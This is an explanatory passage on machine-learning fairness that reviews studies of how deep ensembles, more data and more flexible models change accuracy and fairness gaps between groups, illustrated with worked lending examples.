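Kleinberg and colleagues point out in the legal essay that a model trained on few members of a group will predict less accurately for that group than for the majority, which is a reason to doubt the view. Human judges' inconsistency may affect everyone, but a shortage of data mostly affects small groups, and a new model trained on the same records has the same shortage. We therefore need evidence from comparisons between models to support the claim that updating a model helps disadvantaged groups most.

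### Averaging many networks

*FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of this kind. It studies deep ensembles, in which a developer trains several neural networks separately on the same data and averages their predicted probabilities. The networks in the study had the same design and settings and differed only in their random starting values, the order of the training examples, and the random alterations, such as flips and crops, applied to the photographs.

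Ko and colleagues used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and the harder TinyImageNet. They tested four sizes of ResNet, an older design called VGG16, and two newer ones, MLP-Mixer and ViT. For each design, they found the ten classes on which a single network did best and the ten on which it did worst, then tested an ensemble of 20 networks on both sets. The table gives half of their results. The last column is calculated from their figures.

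| Data and network | Worst ten classes, 1 → 20 networks | Best ten classes, 1 → 20 networks | Share of errors removed, worst / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 49.7% → 59.1% | 92.0% → 94.2% | 19% / 27% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 44.4% → 57.3% | 91.5% → 92.9% | 23% / 16% |
| CIFAR-100, MLP-Mixer | 33.0% → 40.9% | 84.5% → 88.0% | 12% / 22% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 16.6% → 24.8% | 84.2% → 86.6% | 10% / 15% |
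| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 26.2% → 38.7% | 89.2% → 90.3% | 17% / 10% |
| TinyImageNet, ViT | 17.2% → 22.4% | 84.2% → 85.6% | 6% / 9% |

Across all 12 combinations, the worst classes gained between 5.2 and 12.9 points and the best between 1.1 and 3.9. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes was still improving at 20. The advantage for the worst classes also grew when Ko and colleagues tested the ensembles on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged photographs.

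Part of the gain may come from how the classes were chosen. Some classes will have been in the bottom ten because that network happened to do badly on them, and they would probably have scored higher with any other network, even without averaging. The best classes would tend to score lower for the same reason. Testing a second single network on the same classes would have shown how large this effect was.

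These groups are the classes that the model predicts, as in much of the evidence for the opposite view. Ko and colleagues therefore ran another test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the model classifies each person's hair as blond or dark. In the collection, 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so blond men make up about 0.9% of the photographs. With 20 networks, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0% overall and from 9.4% to 21.8% on blond men.

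That is a large gain for a rare group, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four out of five blond men. Ko and colleagues don't give the matching figure for dark-haired men. If the ensemble simply labelled more men blond, it would also have misclassified more dark-haired men.

### Why averaging helps with hard cases

Averaging 20 networks helps only where they disagree, and they disagree most about hard cases. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, two networks gave different answers for 39.9% of photographs in the worst ten classes but 7.8% in the best ten. Ko and colleagues also found that accuracy rose most where disagreement was greatest. They conclude that the networks' failures on these classes were not systematic, so averaging could correct one network's mistake. Most of the variation between networks came from the order of the training examples.

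The process works like the model that imitated New York's judges. Both remove some of the noise in individual decisions by combining many of them, so the people most harmed by that noise benefit most.

Disagreement among networks can help less, however, when there are only two possible answers. Suppose eight of 20 networks correctly label a photograph as an otter, while the other 12 are split among seal, beaver, shrew and mouse. If all the networks are about equally confident, "otter" wins, although most of them were wrong. But if eight of a lender's 20 networks correctly predict that an applicant will repay, the other 12 must all predict default, so the ensemble refuses the loan. Averaging can even do worse than using a single network, which would have had a 40% chance of being right. Results from tasks with 100 classes may therefore exaggerate how much ensembles can help people facing an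 unfavourable yes-or-no decision. Schweighofer and colleagues tested such decisions on protected groups and mostly found larger benefits for the advantaged group.

### Room to gain

There is a simpler reason to expect disadvantaged groups to gain more, which applies to any kind of update. A group's gain can be written as

group gain = old error rate × share of errors removed

where the share is net of any new errors. If the old model is wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and the new one removes a quarter of the errors in each, A gains 2.5 points and B gains 5. B still gains more if the new model is somewhat worse at fixing its errors. The two groups gain equally when the share removed in B is half the share removed in A, because B started with twice as many errors.

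This accounts for much of the pattern in *FAIR-Ensemble*. In nine of the 12 combinations, the ensemble removed a larger share of errors from the best classes than from the worst. The worst classes gained more percentage points of accuracy because they had so many more errors to begin with. With ViT on TinyImageNet, for example, a single network misclassified 83% of photographs in the worst classes and 16% in the best.

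A high error rate leaves room for improvement only if the errors can be removed. Suppose that 18 of B's 20 points of error are irreducible noise, while all 10 of A's can be corrected. A new model could then reduce error by at most 2 points for B and 10 for A, even though B started with twice A's error rate.

A particular method may also fail to remove errors that are removable in principle. Ko and colleagues applied averaging to decision trees that used census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A single tree correctly identified 52.5% of Black high earners. An ensemble of ten trees also identified 52.5%, although the paper's text lists Black people among the groups that benefited. The trees differed only in the random order in which they considered the features, and they probably made almost identical mistakes on this group. For high earners in the "other" racial category,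 the same procedure raised accuracy from 48.0% to 51.8%.

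## The view that a group's gain depends on why the model was wrong about it

Different updates remove different kinds of error, so on the third view an analyst has to find out why the old model was wrong about each group before predicting which groups will gain. Chen and colleagues offer a method that splits a group's error into three parts.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a lender could draw a fresh sample of past borrowers many times and train a model on each sample. For any one kind of applicant, most of the models would make the same prediction, but some would differ. The error then has three parts:

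- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded features. If 80% of applicants with identical records repay, the best prediction is that they all will, which is wrong for 20% of them.
- Bias is the extra error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best one, usually because this type of model is too simple for the pattern. The term has nothing to do with prejudice here.
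- Variance is the extra error that arises because individual models differ from the typical prediction, each having learned from a different sample.

Averaged over a group's members,

group error = noise + bias + variance

A more flexible model reduces bias because it can fit more complicated patterns. More training examples reduce variance, and so does averaging several models if their predictions differ. Noise falls only if the developer records something new about each person. Borrowers with thin credit files (few past loans on record) are a typical case of noise, because two of them can look identical to a lender but behave differently.

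If noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal error rates for both only if it uses new information or predicts less accurately than it could for at least one of them. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend looking for better data before forcing a model to treat groups equally.

The simple sum is exact when error means the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that differs from it is then more likely to be right. Reducing variance therefore harms people for whom the typical prediction is wrong, such as the borrower whom only eight of 20 networks would have approved.

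Noise also affects how much a group can gain. With two possible answers, and the same noise for every member of a group,

error = noise + (1 − 2 × noise) × share of predictions that differ from the best possible ones

With yes-or-no predictions, a group with noisier outcomes gains less accuracy from the same improvement in the model. Suppose an update reduces the share of cases in which the model predicts the less likely outcome by 10 points in both groups. A group with 5% noise gains 9 points of accuracy, while a group with 30% noise gains 4. Chen and colleagues write that noise cancels out when an analyst compares two models, but that is true for squared error and not for the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions.

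### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried their method on three tasks. The first used 32,561 American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without gender as a feature. Their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Among people who earned less, it wrongly labelled 11.1% of men as high earners but only 3.3% of women.

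Increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. To estimate what still more data would do, the researchers fitted a learning curve to each group's errors:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group. The first term is the error that shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error from noise and any lasting bias that would remain even with unlimited data. According to the fitted curves, the gap in missed high earners would settle at about 4 points and the gap in false positives at about 8. The gap in false positives was already 7.8 points, so more census records of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

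Noise may explain part of what remains. Three methods all estimated more noise for men than for women, but the estimates varied widely. One gave 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, while another gave at most 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. Chen and colleagues also searched for occupations where the gap was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded features explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

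The second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using notes that staff wrote during the first 48 hours. White patients made up 70.8% of the 25,879 people in the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. It was much less accurate for Black patients, although their death rate (10.9%) was similar to that of Hispanic patients (10.3%). Neither group size nor base rate explains that difference. More training data reduced error in all five ethnic groups and narrowed some of the gaps, but among cancer patients, error rates still ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups. Some of that range may be due to chance, because the smallest group, Asian patients, had only about 570 members, including those without cancer.

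The book-review task gives the clearest comparison of different improvements. Chen and colleagues predicted the star ratings of 13,244 reviews on Goodreads, a book site, from their text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, the less represented group. Their supplement reports that adding reviews for both groups reduced both errors but left a similar gap between them. Adding features reduced the average error but also left the gap. Adding reviews for only one group reduced the gap far more. Because the fitted curves showed no difference in noise between the groups, the researchers conclude that enough extra reviews of women's books might close the gap.

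### Why sparse groups have higher variance

A model predicts well when its training data contain plenty of similar cases. Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant will do whatever the majority of similar past borrowers did, and that 60% of such people repay. If the training data contain 100 similar borrowers, there is about a 2% chance that most of them happened to default, which would make the prediction wrong. With only 25 similar borrowers, the chance is about 15%. The number of training examples near a given kind of case is called the data density, and predictions for a group with low density have high variance.

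The density of a group's data depends on how varied its members are as well as how many there are. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, analysed a mathematical model in which each group is a cloud of points with its own rule for assigning labels, and one simple classifier learns from both clouds. The classifier could be more accurate for a group with only 10% of the data if that group's points lay close enough together. When the groups were equal in number, it was less accurate for the more widely scattered one, so a developer who balances group sizes may still have a model that serves one group worse.

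More data reduces variance, but a more flexible model increases it. A flexible model makes finer distinctions, for example by treating self-employed borrowers with short credit histories separately from other self-employed borrowers. This can correct a bias, but each prediction then rests on fewer examples, which increases variance most for groups that had few examples to begin with.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A lender has 8,000 training cases from one group and 2,000 from another. With a simple model, variance adds 50/√n percentage points of error for each group, where n is that group's number of training cases. A flexible model removes 3 points of bias from each group but raises the variance error to 200/√n. Later, the lender collects four times as much data from both groups.

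| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases at first | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Variance error, simple model | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Variance error, flexible model | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Gain from the flexible model | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Variance error, flexible model with four times the data | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| Further gain from the extra data | 1.1 | 2.2 |

On a test set with the same 80/20 split, the flexible model raises overall accuracy by 1.0 point, so the lender would probably adopt it, even though the small group loses accuracy. A group benefits from the switch only if it has more than 2,500 training cases, the point beyond which the added variance, 150/√n, is below 3 points. The extra data then help the small group twice as much as the large one. People who saw only one of the two updates would reach opposite conclusions about whether improvements favour well-served groups, depending on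 which one they saw.

### How training weights the groups

Variance is not the only reason that a small group may do badly. Developers usually train a classifier by maximising its average log-likelihood over the training examples. Like overall accuracy, this average is a weighted sum. With 80% of the examples from group A and 20% from group B,

average log-likelihood = 0.8 × A's average + 0.2 × B's average

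*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) gives the same identity for any measure of error averaged over individuals. Training will lower B's average by nearly 0.4 if that raises A's by 0.1.

The weights matter when the model has to compromise between groups. Suppose 70% of A's self-employed borrowers repay but only 40% of B's do, and the model must give all of them the same probability. The log-likelihood is highest at the pooled repayment rate, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%, or 64%. That is 6 points from A's true rate and 24 from B's. Using the pooled rate instead of each group's true rate lowers average log-likelihood by about 0.008 for A and 0.118 for B. The model predicts repayment for everyone, which is right for 70% of A and 40% of B.

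More data in the same proportions would not help, because the pooled rate would still be 64%. A more flexible model with features that distinguish the two kinds of borrower could learn both rates. It would then predict default for B's borrowers and be right about 60% of them, a gain of 20 percentage points, while A's accuracy would stay the same. So a flexible model can also benefit the small group more, if the old model was wrong mainly because it made a compromise that suited the large group.

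The developer could instead give B's examples more weight in training. Rolf and colleagues tested two such methods and found that they helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data. They helped less than a well-chosen mix of data would have, and one of them increased the error on book ratings. Giving a few examples a large weight also increases variance, because the model then depends heavily on those particular examples.

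### Base rates

Two groups can also show different accuracy gains when the update changes their true positive and false positive rates by the same amounts. The true negative rate is the share of a group's actual negatives that the model predicts negative, and

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true negative rate

Suppose an update adds 10 points to the true positive rate and subtracts 2 points from the true negative rate in every group. A group with a base rate of 0.6 gains 5.2 points of accuracy (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2). A group with a base rate of 0.1 loses 0.8 points (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2). Any group with a base rate below one in six loses accuracy.

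Base rates can differ widely between groups. In the census data, outside executive and managerial jobs, 26% of men and 9% of women earned more than $50,000. The same update would raise men's accuracy by 1.1 points and lower women's by 0.9, although high earners of both sexes would be more likely to get a correct prediction. Base rates also help to explain how the random forest could miss a larger share of high-earning women and still be more accurate for women overall. Few women were high earners, so missing them had little effect on women's accuracy.

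### When groups share a model

The lender example assumed that each group's variance depends only on its own data. Most real models learn from all groups' data at once, so a shortage of data from one group can increase errors for the others too.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out what this implies for linear regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of a person's features. Two groups have different ideal weights, or coefficients, but the developer must use one set for everyone, as lenders in the United States generally must. With limited data, the estimated coefficients differ from the best shared ones. A mistake in a coefficient is multiplied by the feature values, so it adds more prediction error for a group whose values are more spread out. If one group's values are 2.5 times as spread out as the other's, its expected squared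 error rises by 6.25 times as much.

Equal sample sizes therefore do not guarantee equal estimation error. In simulations with 30 examples per group and 15 features, error rose more in the group with the greater spread. When the spreads were equal and the sample sizes were 50 and 30, error rose by about the same amount in both groups. The general result is exact only if the developer knows how the features are distributed in each group. Otherwise, an additional error can favour either group, and it grows as the groups' ideal coefficients differ more.

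A small change in total error can also accompany a large shift in error between groups. Suppose a model uses one feature, equally spread in both groups, and the ideal coefficient is 1 for group A and 3 for group B. If the groups count equally, the best shared coefficient is 2, which gives each group a squared error of 1 before noise. If the lender's data instead produce an estimate of 2.1, A's error rises to 1.21 and B's falls to 0.81, so the average rises by only 0.01. In a simplified case with plenty of data, Fallah and colleagues prove that a given group has an almost even chance of doing better under the estimated model than under the ideal shared one. Retraining on a fresh sample of the same size could therefore shift errors from one group to the other while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

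Sharing a model can benefit both groups if similar rules determine their outcomes. In the two-cloud model of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, a group with 10% of the data usually did better when the classifier learned from both groups than from that group alone, provided the labelling rules were fairly similar and the dataset was not too small for the number of features. The large group also gained at intermediate dataset sizes, but the small group's data stopped helping once the large group had plenty of examples. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, though its predictions matched simulations. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in preliminary tests on real data, where training a separate model for each group raised both groups' error rates because each model had fewer examples.

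Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that even when the rules were identical for both groups, the classifier could be much less accurate for a small group if group membership was correlated with the label, particularly when data were scarce. The difference disappeared when the two groups were equally represented.

### When majority and minority accuracy diverge

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model shared by two groups is better for the minority whenever it is better for the majority. For each of six image datasets, they trained 500 models with different designs, training times and settings on data in which the majority typically made up 90% of the examples. They then compared each model's accuracy on the two groups.

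In three of the datasets, the minority was rare but nothing else about the data was misleading. Models that were more accurate for the majority were generally also more accurate for the minority. The other three datasets contained a spurious correlation, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, most of the cats might be indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. The results for these datasets formed a bent curve. Over part of the range, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy, while over the rest the two rose together.

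A controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues supports the explanation that the misleading clue causes the bend. The models had to decide whether the subject of a photograph travels by air or by land. Every training set had 6,000 photographs of vehicles and 4,000 of animals, and half of the 10,000 showed something that travels by air. The researchers changed only how strongly being a vehicle or an animal predicted the answer. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent. A separate test with three groups of equal size also produced a curve, so a curve does not require groups of unequal size.

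A likely reason is that some models rely on the clue more than others, which makes them more accurate where it works and less accurate where it fails. Overall accuracy may still rise when the minority is small.

These groups were kinds of image, and the spurious correlations were much stronger than many found in records about people. But a similar problem could arise in lending if a feature predicted default well for most applicants but led to wrong predictions for a minority. Liang and colleagues compared separately trained models, much as a developer would when choosing a replacement, instead of following one model through successive updates.

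### How far a group's own data determine its error

The learning curves of Chen and colleagues use only the number of examples from the group itself. Rolf and colleagues added a term for everyone else's data:

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and δ is the floor. The constants σ and τ set the size of the two terms, and p and q set how quickly each shrinks. If the developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero, because other groups' data have no effect. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model handles it correctly, σ is zero, and examples from all groups help equally.

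Rolf and colleagues fitted this law to five datasets, with quite different results. In photographs of animals and vehicles, almost all of the improvement came from a group's own examples. Quadrupling the animal photographs would roughly halve the first term for animals. Quadrupling women's records in the census data would reduce the term for women by only 2% or 3%. In photographs of skin lesions, data from other patients helped younger people but did little for those aged 55 and over.

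The law also implies that, if the groups differ only in size, even developers who care only about overall accuracy would do best to train on a larger share of the small group than the population contains, because extra examples reduce error most where there are few. In the lender example, with 10,000 cases in total and the flexible model, the best mix would include about 2,840 from the small group instead of 2,000. This would raise overall accuracy by just 0.04 points, but the small group would gain about 0.7 points and the large group would lose about 0.1. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, overall error also changed little across a wide range of mixes, while the groups' own errors changed considerably.

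The law is hard to fit reliably. For women in the census data, p is so close to zero that the first term is almost constant, and the fitted floor is practically zero. A term that barely shrinks is hard to distinguish from a floor, so the curve does not show whether more records would eventually help. In another test, Rolf and colleagues used small pilot samples of Goodreads reviews to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-served group than equal or proportional sampling. However, for a training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history books ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples.

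*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) proposes a later law that estimates the lowest error a model could reach at each level of unfairness, given its size and the amount of training data. The law has seven constants, so an outside auditor could fit it by training as few as seven small models. It describes models that developers deliberately train to reduce the gap between groups, so it would not show which groups gain from an ordinary update.

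To find out when a group's share of the data matters, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took models already trained to classify chest X-rays, skin photographs or online comments. They trained them further on datasets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether all or none of the additional images showed older patients. For skin photographs, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the additional data included no images from that source.

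Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit more than others from a larger share of the training data. Groups did not consistently benefit more when they were rare in the original data, when the model performed poorly on them, or when their labels were unbalanced. A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups internally, among cases with the same true label. If the model represents older and younger patients with a lung condition similarly, training it on images of either group has nearly the same effect.

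They measured this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simplified setting, they proved that if the difference is at most ε, changing the mix of data can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. In a test with handwritten digits, the difference between two groups was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points even if overall accuracy stayed the same. The correlations they observed are more informative. In two large X-ray models, balancing the additional data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type or angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by two or three points, as expected from the internal differences.

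This is evidence against assuming that a small protected group always needs more of its own data. But most of these models had already learned from both groups, so they had seen a group even when its share was 0%. Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern, with effects up to ten times as large, when they trained models from scratch or retrained all of their layers. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so every example they added for one group replaced an example from the other. A lender that adds another year of loans keeps its old ones, so both groups may gain.

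## Whether combining several models favours the advantaged group

Deep ensembles are a convenient test of the three views because only the number of networks changes, while the training data and network design stay the same. Ko and colleagues found that averaging helped most where a single network did worst. Schweighofer and colleagues applied the same technique to protected groups and concluded that it often benefits the group that is already ahead. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the first mostly compared accuracy and the second compared gaps in decision rates.

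### Fifteen tasks on faces and X-rays

Schweighofer and colleagues trained networks on FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs labelled with each person's age, sex and race. Each network predicted one of these traits, and they compared its results between groups defined by each of the other two. They reduced each trait to two values (under 40 or older, male or female, white or non-white), which gives six tasks. Testing the same networks on UTKFace, which has over 20,000 photographs from other sources, gives six more. The last three tasks use CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, where the network predicts whether an X-ray shows no abnormality and the groups are defined by age, sex or race.

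The researchers used five network designs, three of which were different sizes of ResNet. They trained ten networks for each design on each of four prediction tasks and repeated the procedure five times, for a total of 1,000 networks. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, from replacing a single ResNet50 network with an ensemble of ten. Positive numbers in the last three columns mean wider gaps between groups.

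| Test data and prediction | Groups | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age | Sex | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FairFace, age | Race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| FairFace, sex | Age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| FairFace, race | Age | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| UTKFace, age | Sex | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
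| UTKFace, age | Race | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| UTKFace, sex | Age | +0.9 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| UTKFace, race | Age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| CheXpert, no abnormality | Age | +0.5* | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

*For CheXpert, the figure is the change in AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

In the other six tasks, all but one of the changes in the fairness measures were 0.3 points or less. The exception, a 0.8-point change in equal opportunity when predicting race with groups defined by sex, varied a lot between runs. Overall, the ensemble widened the gaps in some tasks, narrowed them slightly when predicting sex, and otherwise made little difference.

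Most of the gap between groups was already present in the single networks. In the first task, the statistical parity difference was 17.3 points for a single network and 19.4 for the ensemble. Clear changes occurred mainly where the single networks had gaps above five points. Adding a second network to an ensemble changed the gap most, and later ones changed it less. Larger ResNets showed larger changes, and mixing three sizes of ResNet in one ensemble did not remove the effect.

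The evidence is narrower than 15 tasks and 1,000 networks might suggest. The UTKFace results come from the FairFace networks, and the researchers reused each set of predictions, grouping people differently each time. In six tasks, the gaps grew on at least two measures and did not shrink on the third. Four of those six involve the networks that predict age, so if something peculiar to guessing age from a face causes the effect, it would show up in all four.

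### Men and women gained in different ways

In the first row of the table, men appear to have received most of the improvement. Schweighofer and colleagues broke the change down by type of error, so this can be checked. Men are the advantaged group here because they have higher positive and true positive rates, although people gain nothing from having a computer predict their age.

| Effect of the ensemble | Women | Men |
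|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | About the same | Up about 1.7 points |
| False positive rate | Down | Down, but by less |
| Positive rate | Down about 2.2 points | About the same |
| Accuracy (calculated) | Up about 2.2 points | Up about 2.2 points |

The last row follows from the others. Women's true positive rate didn't change, so the 2.2-point drop in their positive predictions must on balance have come from fewer false positives, which raises their accuracy by 2.2 points. Overall accuracy also rose by 2.2 points, so men's accuracy must have risen by about the same amount. The share of men predicted positive hardly changed, so roughly half of their gain came from extra true positives and half from fewer false positives.

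These estimates are rough, because "about the same" could mean a difference of a few tenths of a point. But they agree with an appendix to the paper, where Schweighofer and colleagues report that accuracy rose significantly for both groups in all 15 tasks. They also found no task in which either group's true positive rate fell significantly or its false positive rate rose significantly. The ensembles were therefore an improvement under minimax fairness, which depends only on how well the model performs for the worst-served group.

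The gap in false positive rates also grew, from about 7 points for a single network to about 9 for the ensemble, based on the published averages. Women's rate fell further than men's, so it must already have been lower for the gap to widen. Each sex therefore improved more than the other on the cases where it already did better, which were actual positives for men and actual negatives for women. Schweighofer and colleagues write that women's larger fall in false positives did not offset the growing gap in true positives. In fact, it contributed to the rise in the average odds difference, a measure of unfairness that increases with a gap in either direction.

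Whether this pattern matters depends on what a positive prediction leads to. Suppose the model approved loans and produced the same changes. More men who would repay would get a loan, and fewer women who would default would get one. Rejecting those women would help the lender and might spare some of them a debt they couldn't pay, but women who would repay would be no more likely to be approved than before. Men would then get most of the new opportunities, even though accuracy rose equally for both groups.

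The FairFace results for age and sex imply that men and women in the test photographs have different base rates, so even a perfect model would show a statistical parity difference. If the base rates were equal, the gap in positive rates would lie between the gaps in false and true positive rates, which were about 7 and 15 points for a single network, but it was 17.3 points. Schweighofer and colleagues, however, say that FairFace's designers avoided unequal base rates.

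### Predictive diversity

To explain why groups benefit differently, Schweighofer and colleagues look at how much the networks in an ensemble differ from one another. For one example, predictive diversity is

log(average of the members' probabilities for the true label) − average of the members' log probabilities for the true label

and a group's diversity is the average over its members' examples. Suppose that an ensemble has two networks. If both give the true label a probability of 0.7, the two terms are equal and diversity is 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. The average of the two separate logarithms is −1.20, so diversity is 0.51.

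Diversity measures only how much better the ensemble is than its average member, so high diversity doesn't make the ensemble good. The pair that agreed on 0.7 has a log-likelihood of −0.36, which is better than the disagreeing pair's −0.69.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* why this gain is never negative. The logarithm curve flattens as probability rises, so the logarithm of an average is at least as high as the average of the logarithms. The same holds for the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where the ensemble's improvement over its average member equals the variance of the members' predictions.

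For log-likelihood, diversity is by definition the gain from averaging, so it can't explain why one group gains more than another. The claim that the group with more diversity gains more is informative only for yes-or-no decisions, where diversity and gain are much more loosely linked, as these pairs of networks show.

| Probabilities given to the true label | Diversity | Single networks | Ensemble (cut-off 0.5) |
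|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.02 | Both right | Right |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.08 | One right | Right |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.36 | One right | Wrong |

The last pair has by far the highest diversity, but averaging its two predictions gives a wrong answer, while picking one at random would be right half the time. A group with many such cases would have high diversity and still lose accuracy from averaging.

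Schweighofer and colleagues calculated diversity separately for each group's actual positives and actual negatives. Diversity differed substantially between groups in tasks where the ensemble changed the gaps between them, but only slightly in the other tasks. This is a correlation across a handful of related tasks, and a third factor, such as how hard each group's photographs are to classify, could cause both the differences in diversity and the changes in the gaps.

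The explanation may apply beyond ensembles. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet18 networks with one larger network of similar overall performance. The images on which the ensemble improved most were largely those on which the larger network improved. They didn't compare protected groups, but if the result holds for photographs of people, replacing a small network with a larger one might produce much the same uneven gains as averaging several small ones.

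### Two experiments with pictures of clothes

To test cause and effect, Schweighofer and colleagues created artificial groups from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts. Each input was two pictures joined together. For one group, the second picture was a copy of the first. For the other, it showed a different item of the same type, so that some networks could rely on the first picture, some on the second and some on both.

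As expected, the networks' predictions were more diverse for the group with two different pictures. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, and that group received nearly all the benefit. Its true positive rate rose and its false positive rate fell, while the other group's rates did not change significantly. The equal opportunity difference grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

The second experiment varied the strength of the effect. One group's second picture was pure random noise. The other group's was a blend of noise and a different piece of clothing of the same type, and the researchers adjusted the proportion of clothing in the blend.

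| Share of clothing in the blend | Equal opportunity difference, single network | Change with ensemble | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 20% | 3.3 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| 40% | 6.9 | +3.7 | +2.5 |
| 100% | 7.9 | +5.5 | +3.0 |

With no clothing in the blend, the two groups contained the same kind of pictures, and the ensemble barely changed the gap between them. As the researchers added more clothing, diversity differed more between the groups and the ensemble widened the gap more. Because the researchers controlled the pictures, we can be confident that changing them caused the uneven gains.

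It is less clear that diversity was the reason. A second picture of a shirt also gives more information about whether the item is a shirt. A single network did better on the group with richer pictures, as the second column shows, and an ensemble may use more of the information in those pictures than each network does alone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change how much the networks disagree about one group without changing that group's pictures. Ko and colleagues came closer to this by varying only the source of randomness in training. In most of their tests, changing just the order of the training examples produced a smaller gap between the best and worst classes than changing every source of randomness at once, so the kind of disagreement seems to matter as well as the amount.

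### When a majority vote widens a gap

Both teams found that ensembles help where networks disagree. In Ko and colleagues' tests, networks disagreed more on the worst-performing classes, while in the clothing experiments they disagreed more on the group that single networks already served better. Only some kinds of disagreement help, and a simple voting model shows how a group that starts with lower accuracy can fail to benefit.

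Suppose that three networks vote on whether to approve a borrower who would repay, and that each network makes mistakes independently of the others. If each has a 60% chance of approving, the majority approves with probability 64.8%. If each has a 40% chance, the majority approves with probability 35.2%. If these were the rates for two groups of creditworthy borrowers, voting would widen the gap between them from 20 points to almost 30, or to 51 with 11 networks. Voting raises a group's true positive rate if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below.

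Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) prove a general version of this result in *OxEnsemble*. They call an ensemble competent on a set of cases if its narrow majorities are right at least as often as they are wrong, whatever margin counts as narrow. If an ensemble is competent on every group's actual positives, majority voting can't lower any group's true positive rate below the average rate of the ensemble's members for that group. Voting can still widen the gap between groups, because one may improve more than another. When the networks' errors are independent, a true positive rate above 50% guarantees competence. In the paper's tests on two medical datasets, no ensemble was competent on a group whose rate was below 50%.

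Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is weaker than in the voting example. Deep ensembles also average probabilities instead of counting votes. If three networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.4 to the true label, two are wrong, but the average is 0.58, so the ensemble is right. This may be why averaging helped blond men in Ko and colleagues' photographs, even though a single network usually misclassified them.

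### Why the two studies disagree

Schweighofer and colleagues point to two differences between their work and *FAIR-Ensemble*, by Ko and colleagues. Most of the groups in *FAIR-Ensemble* were classes the network was trained to predict, and the paper compared accuracy instead of standard measures of fairness.

The choice of groups matters because the worst classes had far more room to gain than the best ones, while the network's error rates for men and women in FairFace differ much less. Averaging can also help less when there are only two possible answers.

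The choice of measure matters even more in the age task, which Schweighofer and colleagues use as their main example. The ensemble improved accuracy about equally for both sexes but favoured men when judged by equal opportunity, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would have found no harm.

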